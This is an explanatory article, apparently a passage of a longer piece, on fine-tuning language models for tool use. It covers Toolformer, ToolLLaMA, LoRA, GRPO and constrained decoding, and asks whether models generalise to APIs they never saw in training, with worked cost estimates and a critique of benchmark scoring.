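# Whether fine-tuning a language model for tool use generalises to APIs it never saw in training

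## How a model learns to call tools, and what counts as an unseen API

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A loop picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. On its own, the model cannot look up a train time or cancel an order, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model writes a request in a structured format. Most tools are APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program uses another), and the two words are interchangeable here.

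Developers also fine-tune models for tool use by training a general model further on examples of it. But companies keep adding, renaming and retiring APIs, and many are custom APIs, private to one organisation and so absent from public training data. A model fine-tuned on one set of tools will eventually have to use others, and how well it does so determines how often it has to be retrained.

### One call from start to finish

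Suppose a public library has an API for extending loans. A developer describes it in a schema, a machine-readable account of the tool's name, purpose and parameters. Slightly simplified, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "renew_loan",
  "description": "Extend the due date of a borrowed item.",
  "parameters": {
    "loan_id": {"type": "string"},
    "days": {"type": "integer", "enum": [7, 14, 21]}
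  }
}
```

The program around the model, called the harness, puts this schema into the prompt together with the borrower's message. There is no separate channel for tools. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the definitions go into the system message (the standing instructions in the prompt) in a syntax familiar to the model from its training, and they count as input tokens, which the customer pays for. A borrower writes that she needs two more weeks with the book on loan L-2047. The model then writes a tool call:

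```json
{"name": "renew_loan", "arguments": {"loan_id": "L-2047", "days": 14}}
```

The harness finds the call in the model's output, checks it and runs the library's code, which is what renews the loan. It then appends the result, such as a status of "renewed" and a new due date, to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The model either writes another call or answers the borrower in ordinary words. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and notes that the model receives only the tool's schema and result, never its implementation.

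When the library's API is new to the model, it has only a few lines of schema and the results of its calls to go on. It must pick the right tool, convert "two weeks" to 14, copy the loan number and write the call in a form that the harness can parse. Sometimes it should call no tool. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) use the same prompt for training and testing, and it includes an instruction to answer directly if no available tool applies.

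### Tools in the weights and tools in the prompt

A developer could also leave the schema out of the prompt. If the training data contained enough calls to `renew_loan`, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may already encode its name and parameters. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) write the two designs as conditional probabilities. Let x be the request, y the model's output, T the catalogue of tools and d(T) the text that describes it. The model computes p(y | x, d(T)) when the descriptions are in the prompt, and p(y | x) when the catalogue is in the weights.

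The second formula has the practical advantage of a shorter prompt. Shemla and colleagues worked with a catalogue of 23 tools for industrial equipment, whose descriptions took up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in every prompt. They fine-tuned small models on some 1,700 examples and then removed the descriptions. The best run scored 0.65 on a measure of overlap between the tools in the model's plan and those in a reference plan (1 is perfect). The same model scored 0.47 before fine-tuning, with the full catalogue in its prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the design because Shemla and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model that also had the catalogue. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how plans in this domain usually look.

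The design fails on an unseen API, because nothing in x or the weights indicates that the tool exists. Without the catalogue, the model scored zero before fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model is in much the same position with any tool added later. Shemla and colleagues accept this limitation, since they do not aim to handle unseen tools, and changing the catalogue requires further training. Toolformer, an influential 2023 system with five tools, follows the same design.

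There is reason to expect a model to succeed with a tool it never saw in training only if the prompt describes that tool. Training should then teach the general skill of writing a call that fits whatever schema is in the prompt. *How LLMs are trained for function calling*, an essay on the history of these methods, describes one method. Developers extract functions from a large body of code, have a language model write requests that would need each function, and list similar functions next to the right one so that the trained model has to tell them apart.

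Including schemas in the prompt does not guarantee that a model learns to use them. If the training data keep repeating the same few hundred tools, the model can reduce its errors by memorising the tools and ignoring their descriptions. Commercial models may well both memorise some tools and read schemas. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a handful of common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with them. It reports, without figures, that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

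### Training methods and constrained decoding

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example calls token by token. Write x for the prompt, with its schemas and request, and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the example call. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is small when the model gives high probability to each correct next token. Laskar and colleagues compute it only on the model's own turns, so the schema influences the model's predictions, but the model does not learn to produce it. SFT uses one reference answer per example and does not account for calls that are wrong in form but harmless in effect.

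Reinforcement learning (RL) works from the model's own attempts and rewards the good ones. The variant that recurs in research on tool use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the model makes a group of attempts, a program scores them, and attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

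Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

Laskar and colleagues give 0.2 of the reward for output that parses, 0.3 for the right tool name and 0.5 for the right arguments. In the library example, suppose the model makes four attempts (they use eight). One is correct and scores 1.0. Two ask for 7 days instead of 14, get half the arguments right and score 0.75 each. One does not parse and scores 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.0, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The 7-day calls are wrong, but this training step makes them a little more likely because they score above the group's average. This stops once most of the attempts are fully correct. If all four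 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

Either kind of training can adjust all the weights or only a few. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. The added matrices, called an adapter, also make a small file that developers can swap in and out. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank of 4 cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which makes it at least feasible to store a separate adapter for each catalogue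 of tools.

Constrained decoding involves no training. At each step, the software sets the score of every token that would break a given grammar to minus infinity, which gives it zero probability (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *XGrammar-2*). Once the model has written a tool's name, the software can switch to the grammar for that tool's arguments. For `renew_loan`, the grammar then allows `days` to be 7, 14 or 21, but not "fourteen". Since the grammar comes from the schema at run time, the method works just as well on an API the model never saw in training.

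Constrained decoding cannot, however, choose between values that both fit the schema, such as 7 and 14. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, applied it to five small models, and all their output then fitted the schema. But when one task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model still wrote only the search. The schema allowed a single call, so this output was valid. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Adding the constraint changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for models whose calls were already well formed.

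### Kinds of novelty

An unseen API is one that the fine-tuning data do not contain. That leaves open in what respect it is new, and the possibilities differ a good deal. Take a model whose training included `renew_loan`:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Request for a known tool | "I'm away until the 20th, can I keep my book?" |
| Tool in a known category | `reserve_item`, another library tool |
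| Category | `book_ferry`, where training had no transport tools |
| Dataset | Tools and requests that another team collected, with its own style of schema and request |
| Name | `renew_loan` becomes `fn_17`, and everything else stays |
| Interface structure | One tool, `update_loan`, with a field for the action and a nested object for the details |
| Behaviour | `days` now counts from today, where it used to count from the old due date |
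| Documentation | The description is blank, or too vague to use |

The distinction between new requests, new tools and new categories comes from the test splits of ToolLLM, a 2023 project. The table is not ordered by difficulty, since a ferry-booking tool with a clear schema may be easier for a model to use than a familiar tool with rearranged parameters.

Changing a tool's name or structure without changing what it does is a good test for memorisation. If the score falls when `renew_loan` becomes `fn_17`, the model was relying on the old name. Changing the tool's behaviour causes a worse failure, because a model that relies on its memory of the tool writes a valid call with the wrong effect. Removing the documentation takes away what the prompt-based design depends on, so the model has to find out what a tool does by trying it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) examines this situation.

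Testing on another dataset introduces new tools, but also different phrasing, a different number of calls per request and a different share of requests that need no call, so a lower score is hard to attribute to the tools. Checking the fine-tuning data also can't establish that an API is new to the model, because a popular public API may be absent from that data but appear widely in the web pages used for pretraining. Custom APIs provide a cleaner test, and the one that matters for many companies.

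### Two comparisons

"The model generalises to unseen tools" can mean two things, and each has its own arithmetic. The seen–unseen gap is the fine-tuned model's score on tools from its training data minus its score on unseen tools. The gain over the starting model is the fine-tuned model's score on unseen tools minus the score of the same model before fine-tuning, on the same unseen tools. The following numbers, in per cent, are invented:

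| | Starting model, unseen tools | Fine-tuned, seen tools | Fine-tuned, unseen tools | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 80 | 79 | 1 | +1 |
| Model B | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Model C | 65 | 92 | 55 | 37 | −10 |

Fine-tuning barely improved model A, but a report that gave only the gap between scores on seen and unseen tools would make it look like an excellent generaliser. Model B looks poor by that measure because its gap is 30 points, yet fine-tuning doubled its score on unseen tools. Model C has the best score on the tools it was trained on, but fine-tuning lowered its score on unseen ones. Such losses can be a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier abilities.

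Published claims often rest on only one of two comparisons, either between the fine-tuned model and its starting model or between the fine-tuned model's performance on unseen and familiar tools. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) infers better generalisation to unseen tools from gains over the starting models on outside benchmarks, of up to 25.8% in the precision of tool selection. These gains don't show how much worse the fine-tuned models do on unseen tools than on familiar ones.

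Each comparison can also mislead. A gap between seen and unseen tools may arise because the unseen tools are harder. If the starting model scores 60 on requests for the seen tools and 45 on requests for the unseen ones, the 15-point gap existed before training, and only a wider gap afterwards counts against the training. A gain over the starting model can come from better formatting. In Chavan's 14 tasks, constrained decoding alone raised the average accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model from 0.777 to 0.991. If the starting model loses points for writing a number as a string, fine-tuning can beat it by a wide margin without improving the model's grasp of a new tool.

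### What the scores count

Exact match is the share of test requests for which the model reproduces every call in a reference answer. Laskar and colleagues normalise values first, so that "14" and 14 count as equal and capitalisation doesn't matter. The measure is easy to compute and repeatable, but it gives no partial credit. A renewal for 7 days instead of 14 scores zero, as gibberish would, and so does a legitimate call to another tool that would have had the same effect. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, applies a similar measure to single calls. According to *LoopTool* (2025), a program parses the call into a syntax tree and compares its structure with the reference and with the function's specification.

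Pass rate is the share of requests that the model completes within a fixed number of steps. It suits live APIs, where different sequences of calls can complete the same request, but it requires a judgement about whether each request was completed. Another language model often makes that judgement, and its mistakes affect the score.

To measure task success, the tester checks the state after the model has finished, such as whether loan L-2047 is now due two weeks later. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) explains that the multi-turn part of BFCL judges the final state of a simulated environment, so different sequences of calls can pass. *MAVEN* (2026) describes a stricter variant in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, which also checks whether the model followed the company's policy. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues,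 2026) describes a general shift in the field from scoring calls to scoring whole tasks.

A model that scores high on individual calls can still fail at whole tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be close to the ceiling on BFCL's simpler categories and still fail the multi-turn ones. This is partly because the chance of an error grows with each call. If each call is right 95% of the time and a task needs ten of them, the model finishes about 60% of its tasks, assuming that errors are independent and that it can't recover from them.

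The choice of score also limits which kinds of novelty a test can detect. Exact match compares the call with a reference answer without running it. If the library changes what `days` means, a model that keeps calling the tool the old way will still get full marks until somebody updates the reference answers. A test of task success would show the wrong due date on the first run.

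## Toolformer and the cost of adding one more tool

Toolformer stores its knowledge of how to use tools in its weights rather than in the prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, a general model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system for simple facts. They wrote only a handful of example calls for each tool, and the model generated the rest of the training data.

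### How Toolformer was trained

Toolformer builds its training data from ordinary web text. For each tool, the developers write a prompt that explains how to call it and instructs the model to insert calls into a new passage. The software finds the places where the model gives at least a 5% probability to the marker that opens a call, and keeps the five most likely. The model writes up to five candidate calls at each place, and the software runs them all and records the results. For example, in a passage that gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, one candidate just before the figure queries the question-answering system for the river's length, and the software records the result, "6,853 km".

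A filter then removes the calls that don't help. Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of the passage, i the position of the call, and z whatever the software puts in front of the passage. The filter uses the loss

L(z) = −Σₜ wₜ log p(xᵢ₊ₜ | z, x₁, …, xᵢ₊ₜ₋₁).

The weights wₜ add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so only the words right after the call count. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result, so a call earns no credit for a hint in its own wording. The software keeps the call if

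L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where the threshold τ is 1.0 for most of the tools. A difference of 1.0 means that the result makes the next few tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average. The Nile call scores 2.08, a factor of eight. A search inspired by the headline "Catch this fast train to success!" finds a pop single from 1971, scores 0.92 and narrowly fails. The filter also loses some sensible calls, such as a date lookup before a mention of an Easter egg hunt, which scores 0.33.

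The software writes the surviving calls and their results into the passages, and GPT-J trains on these with the usual next-token loss. The harness runs the finished model's calls in the usual way, but inserts each result in the middle of the text. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
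| Maths word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Date calculations (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model some 25 times its size, on three of these four tests. Only part of its gain over GPT-J comes from using tools. The score on word problems doubled even with calls disabled, perhaps because the training text contained many worked sums. The model also rarely called tools unless the threshold for doing so was lowered, so Schick and colleagues had the harness open a call whenever the marker that begins one was among the ten most likely tokens. When they required the marker to be the single most likely token, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in another test, Web Questions, and its score fell from 26.3% to 19.3%.

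These are gains over the starting model. Schick and colleagues call the tests zero-shot because the prompts contain no worked examples, but the model had trained on all five tools, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can use a sixth, unseen tool.

### Why a sixth tool means training again

Suppose the library wants to add `renew_loan`. Toolformer has no schemas in its prompt, so it can learn about the tool only from training. The developers have to write a new prompt, run it over a large body of text, execute the candidate calls, filter them and fine-tune again. They can reuse the data for the five old tools, because the original model generated each tool's calls in a separate pass. They could then fine-tune the original GPT-J on all six tools, but then every addition takes more compute than the one before. Or they could continue training the existing model on the new tool alone, which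 takes less compute but may make it worse at using the other five.

The method also suits some APIs much better than others. It needs text in which a call would help to predict the next words, and even for the calculator, more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls. Web pages contain very little text that a library's loan system would help to predict. The method also executes every candidate call, which is harmless with a calculator but with `renew_loan` would change the due dates of real loans. Toolformer generates the calls for each tool separately, so its training data contain no examples of one tool's output serving as another's input, and it can't chain tools as a result.

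### Making the examples

Whatever the training method, teaching a model a new tool involves making examples, training on them, checking that the model can still use the old tools, fixing anything it has forgotten and redeploying it.

The best-known figure for the first item is about one developer day per tool, from *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023). A "tool" here is a whole application, with anywhere from 2 to 108 API functions. The developer writes templates that pair a request with its call and leave gaps for the values, such as "extend loan ___ by ___ days", then lists values for each gap. A program fills the gaps at random to produce as many examples as needed. Each function should appear in at least one template, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions. The day also covers a small set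 of worked examples for the harness to put in the prompt.

The improvement from a developer day of work varies a great deal between tools. Xu and colleagues trained one model jointly on the data for all their applications and added worked examples and a fixed set of instructions to its prompt. The success rate of LLaMA-30B, an open model of the time, rose from 0% to 87% on a house-search service but reached only 2.9% on Google Sheets, where the model has to work out which cell to change.

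Since then, language models have come to write most of the training examples. For *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) needed examples of a model searching a library of theorems and then writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One model, Qwen3-32B, was good at calling the search tool, but fewer than 1% of its proofs passed the check. A second, Goedel-Prover-V2, wrote good proofs but had stopped calling tools. They had Qwen search the library for about 250,000 problems and Goedel-Prover write the final proofs. They kept only the proofs that passed the check and used a theorem from the search. This left 18,000 examples, none written by hand.

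Automatic generation removes the need for templates, but the developer must instead provide a copy of the API that a model can safely call thousands of times and a program that can tell a good result from a bad one. Lean comes with an excellent checker, whereas the library would have to build a test database and write rules for what counts as a correct renewal. Chung and colleagues also note that such examples cost significantly more to produce than ordinary question-and-answer data. Adding a custom API may therefore still take a developer about a day, though the work is different.

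### The computing

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counted again each time the model sees them. Every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations. (With LoRA it is nearer four, because the frozen weights need no adjustment.)

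The conversion from operations to time assumes a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100. Toolformer's row gives an upper limit, computed from its longest permitted run of 2,000 steps, where each step uses 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | 7 billion | 8 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 minutes |
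| Toolformer, at most | 6.7 billion | 262 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7 hours |
| Large retraining | 27 billion | 5.9 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 660 hours |

Eight million tokens would be 8,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, a generous amount for one new API. The last row uses the size of one large synthetic tool-use dataset. If a GPU-hour rents for $3, the small update costs about 70 cents and the large retraining about $2,000. Real runs are less efficient, and developers usually try several settings. But even fifty attempts at the small update would cost about $35, well below the cost of a developer's day. For small updates, computing is therefore a much smaller concern than the data, the testing and the forgetting. This no longer holds when each new tool triggers a full retraining, since fifty attempts would cost $100,000.

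### Retesting and redeployment

Adding a tool can cause errors with the existing ones even if the model forgets nothing. After the library adds `extend_reservation`, the model may call the wrong tool when a borrower asks to "extend" something. So the developers have to retest every tool each time they add one, and the number of tools keeps growing.

Running the tests is cheap. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *MCPEvol-Bench* that a single evaluation costs about $0.26 at DeepSeek-V3.2's prices. Even if that covers only one of their 201 tasks, the full set would cost about $52. Writing good tests takes more effort. The researchers had a language model draft the tasks, discarded those that scored too low for solvability or usefulness, and had people review trial runs of the rest. Whoever maintains the catalogue also has to correct the reference answers whenever an API changes.

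Redeployment means replacing the weights on every server that runs the model and keeping the old version available in case the new one has problems. The cost depends on the company's systems, and none of these studies estimates it.

### Forgetting

The most direct evidence that learning new tools can damage a model's use of old ones comes from a small student project, *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026). It divided a set of API examples into four blocks and trained Llama 3.1 8B on one block after another, using a memory-saving version of LoRA. The model named the right API in 87% of the first block's test examples after training on that block, but in 64.3% after training on the fourth. Accuracy on the second block fell from 85% to 62.5%. In another version, the prompts also included the earlier calls and their results, and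 the model finished at 73.8% on the first block. That version used 25% more training tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Each version was run only once, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a fall of more than 20 points on both early blocks is hard to attribute to chance.

Forgetting can be much milder if the training data include some old examples, which is called replay. *TInR* (2026) describes a model that learned a second set of tools with 50 examples from the first set mixed in. Its accuracy on the old tools fell from 60.55% to 58.29%, while its accuracy on the new ones rose from 15.53% to 59.12%.

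Learning to use tools can also damage a model's unrelated abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on ToolAlpaca, a dataset of API descriptions and requests, and tested it on six general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. The general scores fell quickly as SFT brought the model close to high accuracy on the tool calls, but they hardly moved with GRPO, an RL method. The model forgot more the further its outputs on the new task drifted from those of the starting model. RL causes less drift because it reinforces outputs that the model already sometimes produces. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models on tasks other than tool use.

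Developers can measure this drift on the new tool's data alone, so it is a useful early warning. But in the language model experiments it accounted for only about 70% of the variation in forgetting, so it can't replace retesting.

Fine-tuning a model on something else can also damage its tool use. Goedel-Prover-V2 is an extreme case. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, scored 89.4% on the BFCL benchmark. After training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the model scored close to zero, even with explicit instructions to use tools. Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 100 of their theorem-search examples, and the score rose to 83.8%. Those examples contained one tool and none of the general-purpose functions in BFCL. The mathematical training had evidently suppressed the skill without erasing it, and practice with one tool restored it for many others. This is encouraging for unseen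 tools, but only for a model that could already use them.

A repair with 100 examples isn't necessarily a small training run either. The model went through the examples 128 times, which would take about 28 hours at the maximum length on the GPU assumed above.

It is less clear how much forgetting to expect from an ordinary update. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average, but a brief update at a low learning rate should do less harm. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models with very long pretraining forget the most, because they have little spare capacity. High learning rates made the forgetting worse. In their comparison, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, although removing the adapter restores the original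 model.

Preventing the loss of earlier skills also takes extra computation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With SFT, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. Their alternative shows a worked example to a copy of the model, then trains the original, without the example, to match the copy's predictions. The model kept all three skills, but training used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. The small update above would take about an hour instead of 14 minutes, which is worthwhile if it saves a day of repairs.

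### How often APIs change

These costs matter more when they recur often. The best recent counts of tool changes are for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools, in which a program called a server offers a set of tools. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of 515 such servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These changes happened in under two years, since the protocol dates from late 2024. However, many of these servers are young open-source projects, and an established company's APIs probably change more slowly.

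New versions can also be hard to inspect. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counts 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and 72,606 versions published in about a year, an average of between three and four per server. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a developer can't use it to see which versions changed a tool.

For APIs inside companies, *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners who work on systems made of many small services. The practitioners introduce breaking changes, which stop existing programs from working, only every three to six months, so that API users have time to adapt. Most API changes are probably not breaking. In Java libraries, a median of 14.78% of API changes break compatibility, according to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026).

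But a change that is safe for programs may not be safe for a language model. Liu and colleagues added two optional parameters, a minimum and a maximum price, to a tool that looks up train tickets. Old calls still worked, but GPT-5.4, which had the new schema in its prompt, set both prices to zero and found no trains. A model that had memorised the old interface would have done better. Across all the altered servers, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7%.

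Suppose a company has 40 internal APIs and each has a breaking change twice a year, for a total of 80 changes. If a developer needed a day to write new training examples for each change, the examples alone would take 80 working days a year. Retraining once a quarter would limit the number of training runs to four a year, but the model would be out of date for about six weeks on average after each change.

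## ToolLLaMA and the first tests on unseen APIs

A model that could use a new API from its documentation alone would make most of this retraining unnecessary. Several groups tested this idea in 2023, and the largest test was *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a small open model on thousands of real APIs and concluded that it generalised robustly to APIs it had never seen. The model is long obsolete, but later projects reused its data and test design, and researchers found weaknesses in both over the next two years.

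### Training ToolLLaMA

The training data, called ToolBench, come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs on subjects such as weather, sport and finance. A "tool" in ToolBench is a bundle of related APIs from one service. Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 tools and discarded those that failed, responded slowly or returned junk. This left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs in 49 categories.

A program drew a few APIs at a time and put their documentation in a prompt, and ChatGPT wrote requests that would need those APIs. Some requests involve a single tool and others combine several. The program drew each combination from one RapidAPI category or one "collection" (a finer grouping), because tools picked at random rarely fit together in a sensible request.

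ChatGPT also produced the solutions, using live API calls. In ReAct, the usual procedure, the model writes a short thought and a call, receives the result and continues, so an early mistake can spoil every later step. Qin and colleagues instead used a tree search, in which each step is a node. When an approach fails, the model calls a function to give up. The search then returns to an earlier node and prompts the model for a different step, listing what it has already tried there. It stops at the first branch that solves the request. In a trial, ChatGPT completed 35.3% of requests with ReAct, 44.5% when ReAct was repeated until it had cost as much as the tree search, and 63.8% with the tree search.

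The researchers created ToolLLaMA by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the 126,486 successful solutions. Each training prompt contained the documentation of the available APIs, so ToolLLaMA, unlike Toolformer, could learn to read it. However, automated checks in *Quality Matters* (2024) found parameter errors in more than 33% of the training examples.

### Three levels of novelty

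Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on new requests for tools in its training data, on new tools in familiar categories, and on tools from categories that the training data lacked. Besides the pass rate, they measured a win rate, the share of requests on which a judge, itself a language model, preferred the model's solution to one that ChatGPT had produced with ReAct. Ties count as half. These are the results in per cent, with tree search for both models:

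| Tools per request | What is new | ToolLLaMA, pass | ToolLLaMA, win | ChatGPT, pass | ChatGPT, win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Request | 57.0 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 60.5 |
| One | Tool | 61.0 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| One | Category | 62.0 | 54.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Several, same category | Request | 77.0 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Several, same category | Category | 77.0 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| Several, same collection | Request | 66.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 69.0 |

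ToolLLaMA's pass rate doesn't fall from level to level. With one tool, it is 5 points higher on new categories than on familiar tools.

ChatGPT had no fine-tuning on ToolBench, so its scores give a rough idea of how hard each set of requests is. On new tools in familiar categories, it scored 10.5 points higher than in the first row, while ToolLLaMA scored 4 points higher. The requests for new tools may therefore be easier, masking a loss of 6 or 7 points for ToolLLaMA. But each of these two rows covers only 200 requests, so its pass rates have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the loss could be due to chance.

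The only clear drop is in ToolLLaMA's win rate with several tools, from 68.5% to 58.0%. GPT-4's win rate fell almost as much on the same requests, from 73.3% to 63.3%, so most of the drop probably isn't due to ToolLLaMA's training. On these figures, ToolLLaMA does only slightly worse with unseen tools.

### What counted as a pass

The figures depend on ChatGPT, which judged the attempts, and on some lenient rules. An attempt passed if the model tried all the APIs, got nothing useful from them and gave up. If ChatGPT considered a request unsolvable, a refusal passed too. These rules are reasonable for live APIs, since a model can't do much when a service is down. But they reward giving up equally on all three levels, which narrows the gaps between their scores.

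For *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), four of whom had worked on ToolLLM, ran GPT-3.5 with tree search on 200 of the test requests in February 2024. The judge marked only 17 of the answers as solutions, but the pass rate was 50.5%, mainly because the judge labelled 68 requests unsolvable and these passed automatically. In three runs without tree search, it labelled between 23 and 40 of the same requests unsolvable.

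Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and found it right 65% of the time about whether a request was solvable, 68% about whether an answer solved it, and 56% about which of two solutions was better. Qin and colleagues had reported much higher agreement with people, at 87.1% for pass rates and 80.3% for win rates. They noted that human experts often disagreed with one another about which solution was better.

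The APIs had also become less reliable. Only 44.4% of Guo and colleagues' trial calls succeeded, and both ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA fell short of their published pass rates.

StableToolBench repairs the original benchmark. Its server first looks for a stored response to a call, then tries the real API. If both fail, GPT-4 makes up a plausible response from the documentation. StableToolBench also keeps only the 765 of the 1,100 original requests that a panel of three language models considered solvable, and it uses GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT as the judge.

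On the repaired benchmark, ToolLLaMA averaged 46.6% and GPT-3.5 averaged 63.0%. In the original test, ToolLLaMA had been slightly ahead of ChatGPT, by 66.7% to 64.8%. On single-tool requests, ToolLLaMA's scores still did not fall when the tools were new. It scored 44.5% with familiar tools, 48.9% with new tools and 49.6% with new categories, and GPT-3.5's scores rose by slightly more. ToolLLaMA was evidently worse at using tools than it had appeared in the original test, but about as good with new tools as with familiar ones.

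StableToolBench has its own weaknesses. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on only 74% of answers, and it now also simulates the missing APIs. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) instead simulates them with models trained for that purpose. Researchers have generally accepted these weaknesses. *CodeTool* (2025) uses StableToolBench because so many of the original tools are inaccessible, and *Notation Matters* (2026) still uses 330 of its requests.

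### What the prompt gave away

ToolLLaMA also had a lot of help in the main test, because each prompt listed only the few APIs on which ChatGPT had based the request. A company's assistant would have to find the right API among hundreds.

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA with a retriever, a small model that matches requests to documentation, which picked five APIs from the whole collection. The average pass rate rose slightly, to 67.3%, which they attribute to the retriever finding better APIs than the original ones. But for requests that combine tools from one category, the pass rate fell from 81.5% with familiar tools to 68.5% with new categories. It had been 77.0% on both when the correct APIs were supplied. The retriever was trained on ToolBench, so the drop may have come from difficulty finding unseen tools rather than calling them.

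The requests also made the arguments easy to fill in. The instructions to ChatGPT required every request to contain the values the API needs, down to exact road names, so the model mostly had to copy them into the right fields. Real users leave values out or word them differently, like the borrower whose "two weeks" has to become 14.

All the tools also come from one marketplace. Qin and colleagues put each API's documentation into the same layout, and ChatGPT wrote all the requests from the same few prompts. A new category therefore changes the subject of a tool but not its interface structure or the style of the request. A model that has learned to copy values into the listed fields should do about as well on ferry APIs as on weather APIs, which would explain why the scores barely change between levels. If so, we could learn little from the test about how the model handles APIs with a different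 layout.

### APIBench, Gorilla and changed documentation

For a test outside RapidAPI, Qin and colleagues used APIBench. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, had built this dataset from 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public collections. They had also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on it to make a model called Gorilla, in one version with API documentation in the training prompts and in another without. Qin and colleagues gave all the models the correct documentation and measured how often their calls matched the reference, in per cent:

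| Model | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 88.8 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | 89.3 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
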